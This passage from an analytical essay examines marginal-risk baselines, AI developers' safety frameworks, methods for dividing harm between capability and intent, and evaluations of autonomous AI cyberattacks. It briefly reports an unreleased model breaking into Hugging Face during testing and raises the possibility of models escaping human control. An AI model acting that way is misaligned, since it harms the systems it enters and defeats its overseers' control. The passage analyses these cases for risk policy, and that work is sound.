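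### Does this carry over to people who plan an attack?

A suicidal crisis often passes quickly, so a delay of a few hours can be enough for it to end or for someone to help. Lim and colleagues note that many attempts are impulsive and that people often don't go ahead if their preferred method isn't at hand. A small obstacle can therefore save a life, even if the person knows of other methods.

People who plan an attack usually have no such time limit. A gang that wants to steal hospital records can spend weeks comparing tools, and if one stops working, the gang can try another the next day. Such people are like the adaptive attackers in Brown and Cox's example, who change targets when they learn that a plan will fail. The bar fights that interested Zimring are more like suicidal crises, because they are short and people fight with whatever they have. Nobody has shown that the suicide findings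 apply to planned crimes, and those findings probably overstate how much withholding a tool would achieve against a patient attacker.

Someone planning a complicated attack will almost certainly find a substitute for a withheld tool, but the substitute may not be good enough. Even a slightly worse tool can lower the chance of success at every step, and those losses compound.

### Choosing a baseline for AI

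AI researchers account for substitutes when they choose a baseline for measuring marginal risk, the expected harm a tool adds beyond that baseline. Anything in the baseline counts as a substitute people already have. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much a freely downloadable model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search.

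Since then, the other models on the market have become much more capable, so it matters a great deal whether the baseline includes them. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, for example by including only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen also reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently state which baseline they used.

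Suppose a certain fraud succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 28% of the time with models already on sale, and a company is about to release a model that would raise this to 30%. The new model adds 20 percentage points measured against a pre-AI baseline, but only two against a post-AI baseline. The first figure measures how much more dangerous AI has made fraudsters. The second measures how much the company would lower the success rate by withholding its model, provided that fraudsters would use the existing ones instead.

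If companies use only the post-AI figure and update it after every release, each model can seem acceptable on its own while the accumulated risk does not, a danger that Alaga and Chen describe. Suppose ten models come out one after another and each adds 10% to the risk of the one before. After the tenth, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10). A rule against raising risk by more than 50% over the previous model would allow all ten. The same rule with the baseline fixed at the start would stop the fifth, which would bring the total increase to 61%.

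*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, lists other baselines that evaluators use: human performance on a task, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The brief focuses on comparisons with a competitor's model because a company might use them to justify weakening its own safeguards.

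### What companies say they will do if a rival is careless

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them measured risk relative to competitors, explicitly or by implication, though the wording differed in important ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, partly because an unreleased model had broken into the AI company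 Hugging Face during testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the Preparedness Framework to classify the company's Astra model.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed for weaker security on a model if public models with weaker security had capabilities that were not meaningfully different. Microsoft counted the help a model gave beyond what existing tools provided, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools might or might not include other companies' AI.

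Meta set the most demanding test for calling a model dangerous. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If that test is taken literally, neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because an attacker deprived of one could use the other.

Anthropic once had a clause much like OpenAI's, under which it might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It has since rewritten its policy, and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the rewrite dropped an earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already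 in place.

Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models pose anyway. If it relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk that already exists.

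If there is strong evidence that all competitors building the most capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic also commits to matching or exceeding their safeguards and to delaying its models until it can.

The same policy includes a fixed baseline. One of its thresholds concerns models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The policy uses this pre-AI baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and may use a post-AI one to help decide whether to go ahead regardless. Using both seems better than using either alone, because the growing total risk stays visible even if the company decides that holding back would achieve little.

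### When matching a careless rival makes things worse

Suppose a company weakens its safeguards because a rival's model is just as capable and less protected. Total misuse will stay the same only if people who want to do harm already know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions reliably hold. A would-be attacker may try only the best-known model and not realise that an obscure one would help. Moving from a commercial service to a model he has to run himself takes money and skill. And two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

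The company also has to judge a rival's model without seeing all its safeguards, and may have to rely on the rival's publicity. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it had not yet worked out whether the model needed them.

The argument from substitution applies only to people who choose a tool in order to do harm, so it gives no reason to relax protections against unintended harm. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people it hurts depends on how many people use it, and a second model with the same flaw puts more users at risk. Similarly, if each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

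### Is marginal risk just an excuse?

Critics object to using marginal risk to decide what is acceptable, whichever baseline a company picks. If a laboratory's security were so poor that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, hardly anyone would think its conduct became acceptable because a second laboratory opened with equally poor security. "Everyone else is doing it" is rarely a good defence for endangering other people, and if every company uses it, none has a reason to stop. Companies can also make each increase look smaller by releasing models more often. If ten companies each add 1% of the original risk every month, the total grows by 10% of the original risk each month.

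A small marginal risk is less reassuring when the situation is more dangerous. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, and the first such system has a 90% chance of causing one. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%, compared with about 86% if there were only two companies. The third company could truthfully say that it added only about three percentage points, even though the total risk is intolerable.

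One argument for the concept is that a decision should be judged by the difference it makes. Without a baseline, a model that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook would be blamed for everything the textbook already made possible. Comparisons are also easier to test. Researchers can measure whether people do better at a task with a model than without it, but nobody can measure the yearly probability of an unprecedented disaster. Safeguards also take time and money to build, and they sometimes block people with legitimate reasons to ask. If they prevent no harm because attackers use other tools, the effort would do more good elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

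Other industries use comparisons of this kind without much controversy. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This is a demanding standard for railways because existing ones are already quite safe. But a relative standard protects people only if the baseline is acceptable. No regulator would let an airline cut its maintenance because a competitor had a worse safety record.

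The critics are right that a small marginal risk isn't enough to make a company's conduct acceptable, but a company does need to know the marginal risk to judge whether withholding a particular model would prevent harm, as the defenders say. Marginal risk doesn't measure whether the total risk is tolerable, and no single company controls that total. If every developer's best choice is to continue and the result is still too dangerous, only an agreement among developers or a government can change it.

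### Models that nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models are the biggest limit on what a company can achieve by withholding its own model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, monitor how people use them or ban a customer. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so if a company keeps a dangerous capability from the public, an open model with a similar capability may appear within a year.

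Withholding still has some benefit. In the example of ten models that each add 10% to the risk, suppose that the open models are always two steps behind. If every developer of closed models restricted its latest two, attackers would have about 17% less risk-raising capability than if they could use the newest. They would stay two steps behind as long as progress continued at the same pace. The benefit would be larger if the newest two models suddenly made attackers much more capable, though the open models would eventually make the same jump. A company acting alone would achieve much less if its closed rivals sold something equivalent without restrictions.

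The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a head start of several months gives companies time to find and fix many of them before criminals have the same ability. If the danger is a method for making a weapon with no ready defense, the delay mostly postpones the harm.

Switching to an open model also takes effort. The largest ones need expensive hardware, which users must either buy or rent from a hosting company that may have its own rules. If people who misuse AI are at all like the people in the suicide studies, this obstacle will stop some who act on impulse or have little skill, but not a patient and well-funded group. This suggests that withholding a closed model works best against the least determined attackers, though the inference is from a very different kind of act.

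An open release can give attackers a new substitute and other developers a reason to guard their own models less closely. Under the frameworks that Google DeepMind and Microsoft had published by October 2025, a capable open model could reduce the marginal risk that either company attributed to its own, and Google DeepMind could respond by weakening security. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when they set security levels, but it is less clear whether they may do so for other safety measures.

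## Can harm be divided into a share for capability and a share for intent?

People arguing over blame often want to know what percentage of the harm is due to the tool and what percentage is due to the people who used it, which is different from marginal risk. When causes multiply, as attempts and success rates do in the expected-harm formula, a definite amount of harm would disappear without the tool, but there is often no single correct percentage to attribute to it.

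Suppose, with made-up numbers, that before AI criminals attempt a certain fraud 200 times a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 200 units a year. With AI there are 300 attempts and 4% succeed, so the expected harm is 1,200. Two further worlds are possible, in which only one of the two numbers changes:

| Expected harm | 1% succeed | 4% succeed |
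|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts | 200 | 800 |
| 300 attempts | 300 | 1,200 |

The total increase is 1,000 units. The higher success rate alone would have added 600, and the extra attempts alone would have added 100. The remaining 300 is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that appears only when both causes are present. Here it arises because the increase of three percentage points in the success rate also applies to the 100 extra attempts (100 × 0.03 × 100 = 300).

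We can also work backwards from the world with AI. Cancelling the gain in the success rate would cut the harm from 1,200 to 300, which averts 900 of the added 1,000. Cancelling the extra attempts would cut it from 1,200 to 800, which averts 400. The "preventable shares" are therefore 90% and 40%, which sum to 130%. Each share is a correct forecast of what one remedy would achieve by itself. They overlap because either remedy removes the 300 units of harm that come from the interaction, so adding the shares counts those units twice.

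### Extra attempts are not extra intent

The number of attempts doesn't necessarily measure intent separately from capability, because the higher success rate may have drawn in the extra attempts without any change in people's motives. In that case AI caused both increases, and removing it would avert 1,000 units of harm, returning the total to 200. If a recession produced the extra hundred attempts and AI raised only the success rate, removing AI would avert 900 units. The amount averted is definite in each case, but the four numbers in the table are consistent with both.

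Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with causes that affect one another. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) studied risk factors for stroke, such as poor diet and high blood pressure. They estimated how much further the number of strokes would fall if one risk factor disappeared after others had already gone, which epidemiologists call a sequential attributable fraction. A better diet prevents some strokes directly, so fewer are left for blood pressure treatment to prevent. It also lowers blood pressure, an effect the usual calculations ignored. Ferguson and colleagues drew a diagram of which factors cause which, then simulated the population again after removing each factor.

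In the fraud example, cancelling the success gain first averts 900 units, and cancelling the extra attempts afterwards averts another 100. In the opposite order, cancelling the extra attempts averts 400 and cancelling the success gain averts 600. The total is 1,000 either way. But if the extra people were trying only because the fraud had become easier, cancelling the success gain would also remove the extra attempts and so avert all 1,000 units.

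### Why the percentages can exceed 100

The overlap is less strange if a harmful event can have several causes. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a cause of a case of disease as something without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, other conditions being fixed. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable, and each condition in the set is a component cause. For example, someone might break a hip in a fall because a head injury years earlier damaged their balance and the path was icy that day. If the fall needed both, it makes no sense to attribute 60% of the break to the injury and 40% to the ice.

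Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If smoking and drinking cause these differences, smoking accounts for 75% of the cases in the last group, because without it the rate would be 3 instead of 12. Drinking accounts for 67%, because without it the rate would be 4. The percentages add up to more than 100% because cases that need both causes are counted under each. As researchers identify more causes, the sum of such percentages has no upper limit.

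By this measure, intent accounts for 100% of misuse, because misuse is defined as intended harm. If AI caused both changes in the fraud example, it accounts for 1,000 of the 1,200 units, or 83%. The slogan "people kill people" is therefore true in one sense, but it doesn't imply that the tool's share must be small.

Scientists have made that inference about cancer. In the 1970s a paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this objection fallacious because one case can have several of these causes. The estimate may still have been too high for other reasons. It would be the same mistake to add up the shares of cybercrime due to poverty, careless security and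 weak policing, and conclude that little was left to attribute to AI.

The cause that seems responsible can also depend on which factor varies among the cases compared. Certain fowl develop yellow shanks (lower legs) only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, an investigator who compares people using the same AI agent will find that those with bad intentions do the damage, and may attribute all of it to intent. The Seoul police figures compare one suspect before and after he got an agent, which draws attention to the agent. Neither comparison shows that the other cause was unimportant.

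Even a single percentage can be ambiguous. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine former soldiers who took part in a nuclear weapons test. Within twenty years 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have happened by then without the exposure, is 6 out of 24, or 25%. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, it harmed all 24 people, and the etiologic fraction, the proportion of cases in which it played a causal part, is 100%. If it instead caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18, both fractions are 25%. The counts are the same either way, so a larger study could not show which happened.

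In the fraud example, 12 frauds succeed with AI and 2 would have succeeded without it. The excess fraction is 83%, assuming that AI prevented none. If AI also helped with the two that would have succeeded anyway, perhaps by getting the money out sooner, the etiologic fraction is 100%. A count of crimes in which the criminal used AI measures neither fraction, because AI may have made no difference to some of those crimes.

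### Bricks, mortar and variance

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic argument against dividing up causes that interact. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. For the same reason, Lewontin thought it made no sense to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment.

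Scientists often try to get around this by studying variation. They estimate how much of the difference in height between people goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment, rather than dividing one person's height. The usual method is analysis of variance, which splits the spread of outcomes into a part for each factor, a part for their interaction and a random remainder. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with a different one. The percentages depend on which genes and environments happen to be common in the population, so they don't show what would happen if someone changed the environment. Even a trait that is entirely heritable in a population can respond to a simple environmental change.

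Such percentages can change greatly as AI use spreads, as the fraud example shows. Suppose that half of all towns have 200 attempts a year and half have 300, and that, independently, half have a 1% success rate and half have 4% because fraudsters there use AI. An analysis of variance would attribute 87% of the variation in harm to success rates, 10% to attempts and 3% to their interaction. If AI spreads until 99% of towns have the higher success rate, the same analysis would attribute 12% to success rates and 87% to attempts. AI still quadruples the harm in any town where fraudsters use it, but it no longer explains much of the difference between towns because they use it in nearly all of them.

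This is a serious problem for inferring AI's importance from correlations. As a tool becomes universal, harm will tend to correlate with differences among the people who use it. The philosopher Northcott, who extended Lewontin's critique some thirty years later, also concluded that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure the strength of causes.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much each cause contributed to an event from how much difference it made. If gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, physicists can say how much each contributes to its acceleration without looking at other particles, because each force has its own size and direction and the forces add. Genes and environment can't be separated this way when both have to work together to produce an outcome. It still makes sense to ask what difference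 one of them made, but the answer requires a comparison with another situation. Similarly, there is no fact about how many of the 100 units lost in one AI-assisted fraud came from the software and how many from the fraudster's greed, but the loss can still be compared with what he would have taken without the software.

Neither argument rules out shares in every case. Lewontin accepted that an analysis of variance describes causes properly when their effects add, so that a change in one factor has the same effect whatever the level of the other. Expected harm adds across separate routes of attack. If phishing does 300 units of damage a year and break-ins at hospitals do 700, it is reasonable to say that phishing is responsible for 30% of the total, provided neither contributes to the other. Within each route, however, attempts multiply with the chance of success, so the harm can't be divided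 this way.

The effects of small changes are also nearly additive. If the number of attempts rose from 200 to 210 and the success rate from 1% to 1.1%, the extra attempts alone would add 10 units of harm, the higher success rate alone would add 20, and the interaction would add 1. Any sensible way of dividing the 31 units would give much the same result. Lewontin replied that this defence justifies only a local answer, one that holds close to the starting point. Someone who expects AI to make modest differences can use that answer, but a quadrupled success rate is too large a change for it.

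### Rules that make the shares add up

Demographers have long needed to divide differences of this kind. Two cities may have different death rates because one has older residents, because people of the same age die more often there, or both. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating these components in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain that she gave two versions. One reports the interaction as a third component, which for the fraud example gives 600, 100 and 300. The other has only two components, and weights the change in each factor by the average of the other factor before and after:

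success rate: 250 × 0.03 × 100 = 750

attempts: 100 × 0.025 × 100 = 250

Here 250 is the average number of attempts and 0.025 is the average success rate. The interaction is still present, but the averaging assigns half of it to each factor. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, has a chapter on rates that are products of several factors, which is the form expected harm takes.

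The Shapley rule, from game theory, gives the same result by a different method. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the total across every possible order of joining. If the success rate changes first, it adds 600 and the extra attempts then add 400. If the attempts change first, they add 100 and the success rate then adds 900. The average is 750 for the success rate and 250 for attempts. Ferguson and colleagues use the same averaging to calculate what epidemiologists call average attributable fractions. Ten causes have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so they recommend sampling at least a thousand at random.

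*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) defends the rule as the only one with four attractive properties. The shares add up to the total, they don't depend on an arbitrary ordering of the factors, a factor that never affects the outcome gets nothing, and a factor's share of a sum of outcomes is the sum of its shares of each outcome. These are good reasons to prefer the rule if one has to divide the total, but they don't show that the harm is actually made up of these shares. In one of the paper's worked cases, a factor does nothing unless a second factor is present, yet it gets half of what the two do together.

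The shares also depend on how the analyst describes the causes. Suppose the fraud has two steps and AI doubles the chance of success at each, raising the overall rate from 1% to 4%. If the analyst counts the steps as separate causes, the Shapley share of the extra attempts falls from 250 to about 233, though the fraud itself hasn't changed. An extension of the rule lets the analyst group the two steps, which restores the 250, but the analyst then has to decide which causes belong together.

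Another reasonable rule uses ratios. The harm rose sixfold because the success rate rose fourfold and attempts rose 1.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale these factors add, so the success rate accounts for 77% of the increase and attempts for 23%. This rule also doesn't depend on order and leaves no interaction to allocate, but it works only for products. The gap between 75% and 77% is small here, but no further fact about the frauds could show which figure is right. Reporting that the success rate quadrupled and attempts rose by half is more informative than either percentage and requires no rule.

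A Shapley share can also be very misleading as a forecast of what removing one factor would achieve. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* (2026) models people who must get past eleven barriers to successfully challenge an algorithm's decision. The Shapley shares are fairly even, and the largest, for lack of legal knowledge, is 11%. But removing one barrier achieves almost nothing, because the other ten still stop nearly everyone. The paper therefore treats the shares as a way of allocating a total within the model, "not as a causal claim".

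The following table shows which question each measure can be used to answer, assuming that AI caused both changes and that either could be cancelled without affecting the other.

| Question | Measure | Answer in the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would disappear without AI? | Marginal risk | 1,000 units |
| What proportion of the harm with AI is that? | Excess fraction | 83% |
| How much would one change have added by itself? | Effect of a single factor | Success rate 600, attempts 100 |
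| How much appears only when both change? | Interaction | 300 |
| How much would cancelling one change avert? | Preventable share | Success rate 900, attempts 400 |
| How much more would a second remedy avert after the first? | Sequential attributable fraction, in units | Attempts 100 if second, success rate 600 if second |
| What goes with the differences between places today? | Analysis of variance | Depends on how common AI is |
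| How can one divide the increase so that the shares add up? | Shapley rule, or Kitagawa's two components | Success rate 750, attempts 250 |

### Does liability require a split?

The best argument for dividing harm into shares is that some decisions can't be made without them. If a court orders two companies to pay for a loss they both contributed to, it has to decide how much each owes. It can't charge each company for all the harm that would have been avoided without its contribution, because in the fraud example that would collect 1,300 units for an added loss of 1,000.

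Greenland and Robins discuss this problem for workers who got lung cancer after both smoking and exposure to asbestos. They divide the cases into those due to asbestos but not smoking, those due to smoking but not asbestos, and those due to both. Each responsible party pays for the cases due to its exposure alone, plus some agreed proportion of the joint cases. Applied to the frauds, a party responsible for the higher success rate would pay

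600 + (*p* × 300)

where *p* is its proportion of the interaction, and a party responsible for the extra attempts would pay the rest. The Shapley rule sets *p* at one half. But *p* could be anywhere from zero to one, so the first party could owe anything from 600 to 900 without any dispute over the facts.

Greenland and Robins call the choice of *p* a legal problem, not a scientific one. Both exposures were necessary for the joint cases, so in a causal sense each is fully responsible for them, but that doesn't mean both parties should pay the same. Greenland and Robins noted in 1988 that American courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos compensate smokers in full, which in effect sets *p* at one for asbestos.

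Rules for splitting harm also can't make up for missing facts. In the 1980s Senator Orrin Hatch proposed paying radiation victims the attributable fraction of full damages. For the 24 soldiers with leukaemia, that fraction could be 25% or 100%, depending on how radiation causes the disease. Under another rule, victims get full damages if the exposure more probably than not caused the illness, and nothing otherwise. Either all 24 soldiers would be paid in full or none would be paid.

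Legal scholars have also tried to compare causes directly. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examined the different meanings of calling one cause more important than another, and whether courts could use such comparisons to apportion responsibility. A court would first have to choose one of these meanings. It may also consider factors missing from the fraud table, such as whether an AI developer ignored warnings or could cheaply have prevented the misuse.

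Compensation is a special case because a victim should normally not recover more than the loss. Blame has no such limit, so a fraudster who planned the crime isn't 75% less guilty just because software quadrupled his chance of success, and a developer who carelessly supplied that software isn't excused just because someone else chose to use it.

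## Can the methods used on weapons be used on AI?

The fraud example assumed that someone knew how often frauds succeed with and without AI. For guns and poisons, researchers got such figures by comparing attacks made with different weapons, comparing guns of different calibres, and recording what happened when a poison left the market. Each of these methods has a counterpart for AI. Researchers can also choose at random who gets an AI tool, which nobody could do with guns.

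Applying these designs to AI is an argument by analogy, not an established method. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to measure what AI adds to a person's ability to do harm, and builds on research into how people use computers, not on criminology.

### Similar attacks with and without AI

An AI version of Zimring's comparison of guns and knives would compare how often attacks of the same kind, on similar targets, succeed with and without AI. Researchers would need a count of all attempts, including failures, along with a record of which attackers used AI and some sign of what each attacker wanted. Zimring's police files had gaps but covered both weapons, whereas the detailed accounts Anthropic has published cover only attacks that used its models.

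The best-known case came to light in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company believes was Chinese state-sponsored, used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The agent also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

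The share of the work that AI did does not measure its effect on the outcome. The group may have saved most of its labour costs but broken into the same organisations that a larger staff would have reached without AI, or every success may have depended on AI. Determining which is true requires the success rate of similar groups without AI, and nobody has published one to compare with "a small number" out of about thirty.

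In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

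Guru and colleagues' score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They add these components instead of multiplying them, so that a user with no bad intent who accidentally makes a working attack tool still scores above zero. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, and they don't present the score as a forecast of success. But a score built this way can't separate capability from intent, because the average could rise if users became more hostile, if the model helped them more, or if they chose bigger targets.

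Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closer to a comparison. It defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges this by the speed, scale and depth of each operation. One suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations with largely automated tools. In another case, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, because individuals sustained campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

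This may well be right, but it is an expert's judgement of what would have happened otherwise, with no group of unaided attackers for comparison. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable cases and that they aren't typical. They would therefore give a poor estimate of the average effect, just as front-page murders would give a poor estimate of how often gunshots kill.

Even a much larger collection of cases would be hard to use. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and nobody keeps central logs for downloaded models. Press reports fill some gaps. For example, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But a victim may never learn whether the attacker used AI.

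Uneven detection can even reverse the result. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with AI and 1,000 without, and 5% of each succeed. Investigators learn of every success, one in ten failures with AI (because the developer keeps logs), and one in fifty failures without it. The recorded success rate would be 34% with AI and 72% without, so AI would seem to halve an attacker's chance of success even though it made no difference.

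Comparisons of attacks with and without AI can also be biased by who adopts it first. If skilled attackers do, attacks with AI will succeed more often whether or not it helps, just as gun attacks would kill more often if determined killers chose guns. If novices adopt it first, the comparison will understate AI's effect. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28), but every account in their data belonged to someone who used AI, so this doesn't settle whether users are more skilled than non-users. Once nearly all attackers use AI, the few who don't will be an unusual group to compare them with.

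Comparing different attacks by the same person, as Wells did with prisoners in Nebraska, would control for lasting differences in skill and temperament. The Seoul data thief is one such case. Interviews with convicted hackers could supply more, and chat logs would be more reliable than years-old memories of intent. But logs record only what a user told the system, and the 2025 espionage group disguised its purpose.

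### How far is each attacker from doing harm?

Researchers making a matched comparison also have to decide what to match on. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, offers an answer based on ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff and access. AI can add rungs, but a state laboratory already has most of them and a novice has few. A high gate is hard to reach, but the harm behind it isn't necessarily worse.

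CSIS would have evaluators specify the harm, the actor and what the actor already has. Evaluators would then identify which bottleneck the model removes and how it affects speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required. They would also record the human work and physical obstacles that remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

On this account, AI doesn't have a single effect the way a larger bullet does. Suppose an attack needs five resources, of which an expert has four and a novice has one, and AI supplies the one the expert lacks. The expert can now carry out the attack, but the novice still can't. Whether a study found that AI made a difference would therefore depend on whether it tested experts or novices.

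The ladder picture has its own weakness, because it wrongly suggests that the steps are interchangeable. No amount of advice on uranium enrichment makes up for having no centrifuges. Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step handles this better, since one impossible step makes the overall probability zero. The ladder also shows only what an actor could do, and a state laboratory may stay just below the gate for decades without wanting to go through it.

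### Successive models on the same task

Comparing calibres worked because few shooters seemed to have chosen a calibre to match their intentions. With AI, researchers can choose the models themselves. They give each model the same goal, tools and budget, and see how far it gets. Differences in the attacker's determination can't explain the results, so this comparison is better controlled than any Braga and Cook could make with police files.

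As Anterola and colleagues describe, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Fully compromising it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives later results, as does a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published by the US center (CAISI, 2026). By December 2026 AISI had moved on to a harder network, Zero Energy.

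| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Best result CAISI reported by August 2026 | 7 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

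With ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the gap between 3 and 6, but not the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the newer model a head start, so its figures may make it look better than it is. AISI still regards its results for both models as a lower bound on what they can do.

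How much more dangerous one model is than another depends on what the researchers count. On The Last Ones, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, less than twice as far as Kimi K3, which reached step 17. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with as many as seven for the best models. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, CAISI found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Braga and Cook did not have this problem because the outcome they measured was death.

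Results also depend on the test setup and the version of the model. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and thinks results would keep improving with a higher limit. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than an earlier one with the same name.

All these attempts began inside the network, with no human attacker and no defenders. They therefore measure only part of the probability of success, and Anterola and colleagues accept the range as a stand-in for capability, not as an estimate of how often real crimes succeed. Suppose an attacker gets into a network 5% of the time, and a better model raises the chance of finishing the job from 10% to 70%. The overall success rate rises sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.5%, but 95% of attacks still fail because the attacker never gets into the network. The test also can't show how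 many more people would attempt an attack.

### Releases, withdrawals and changes in access

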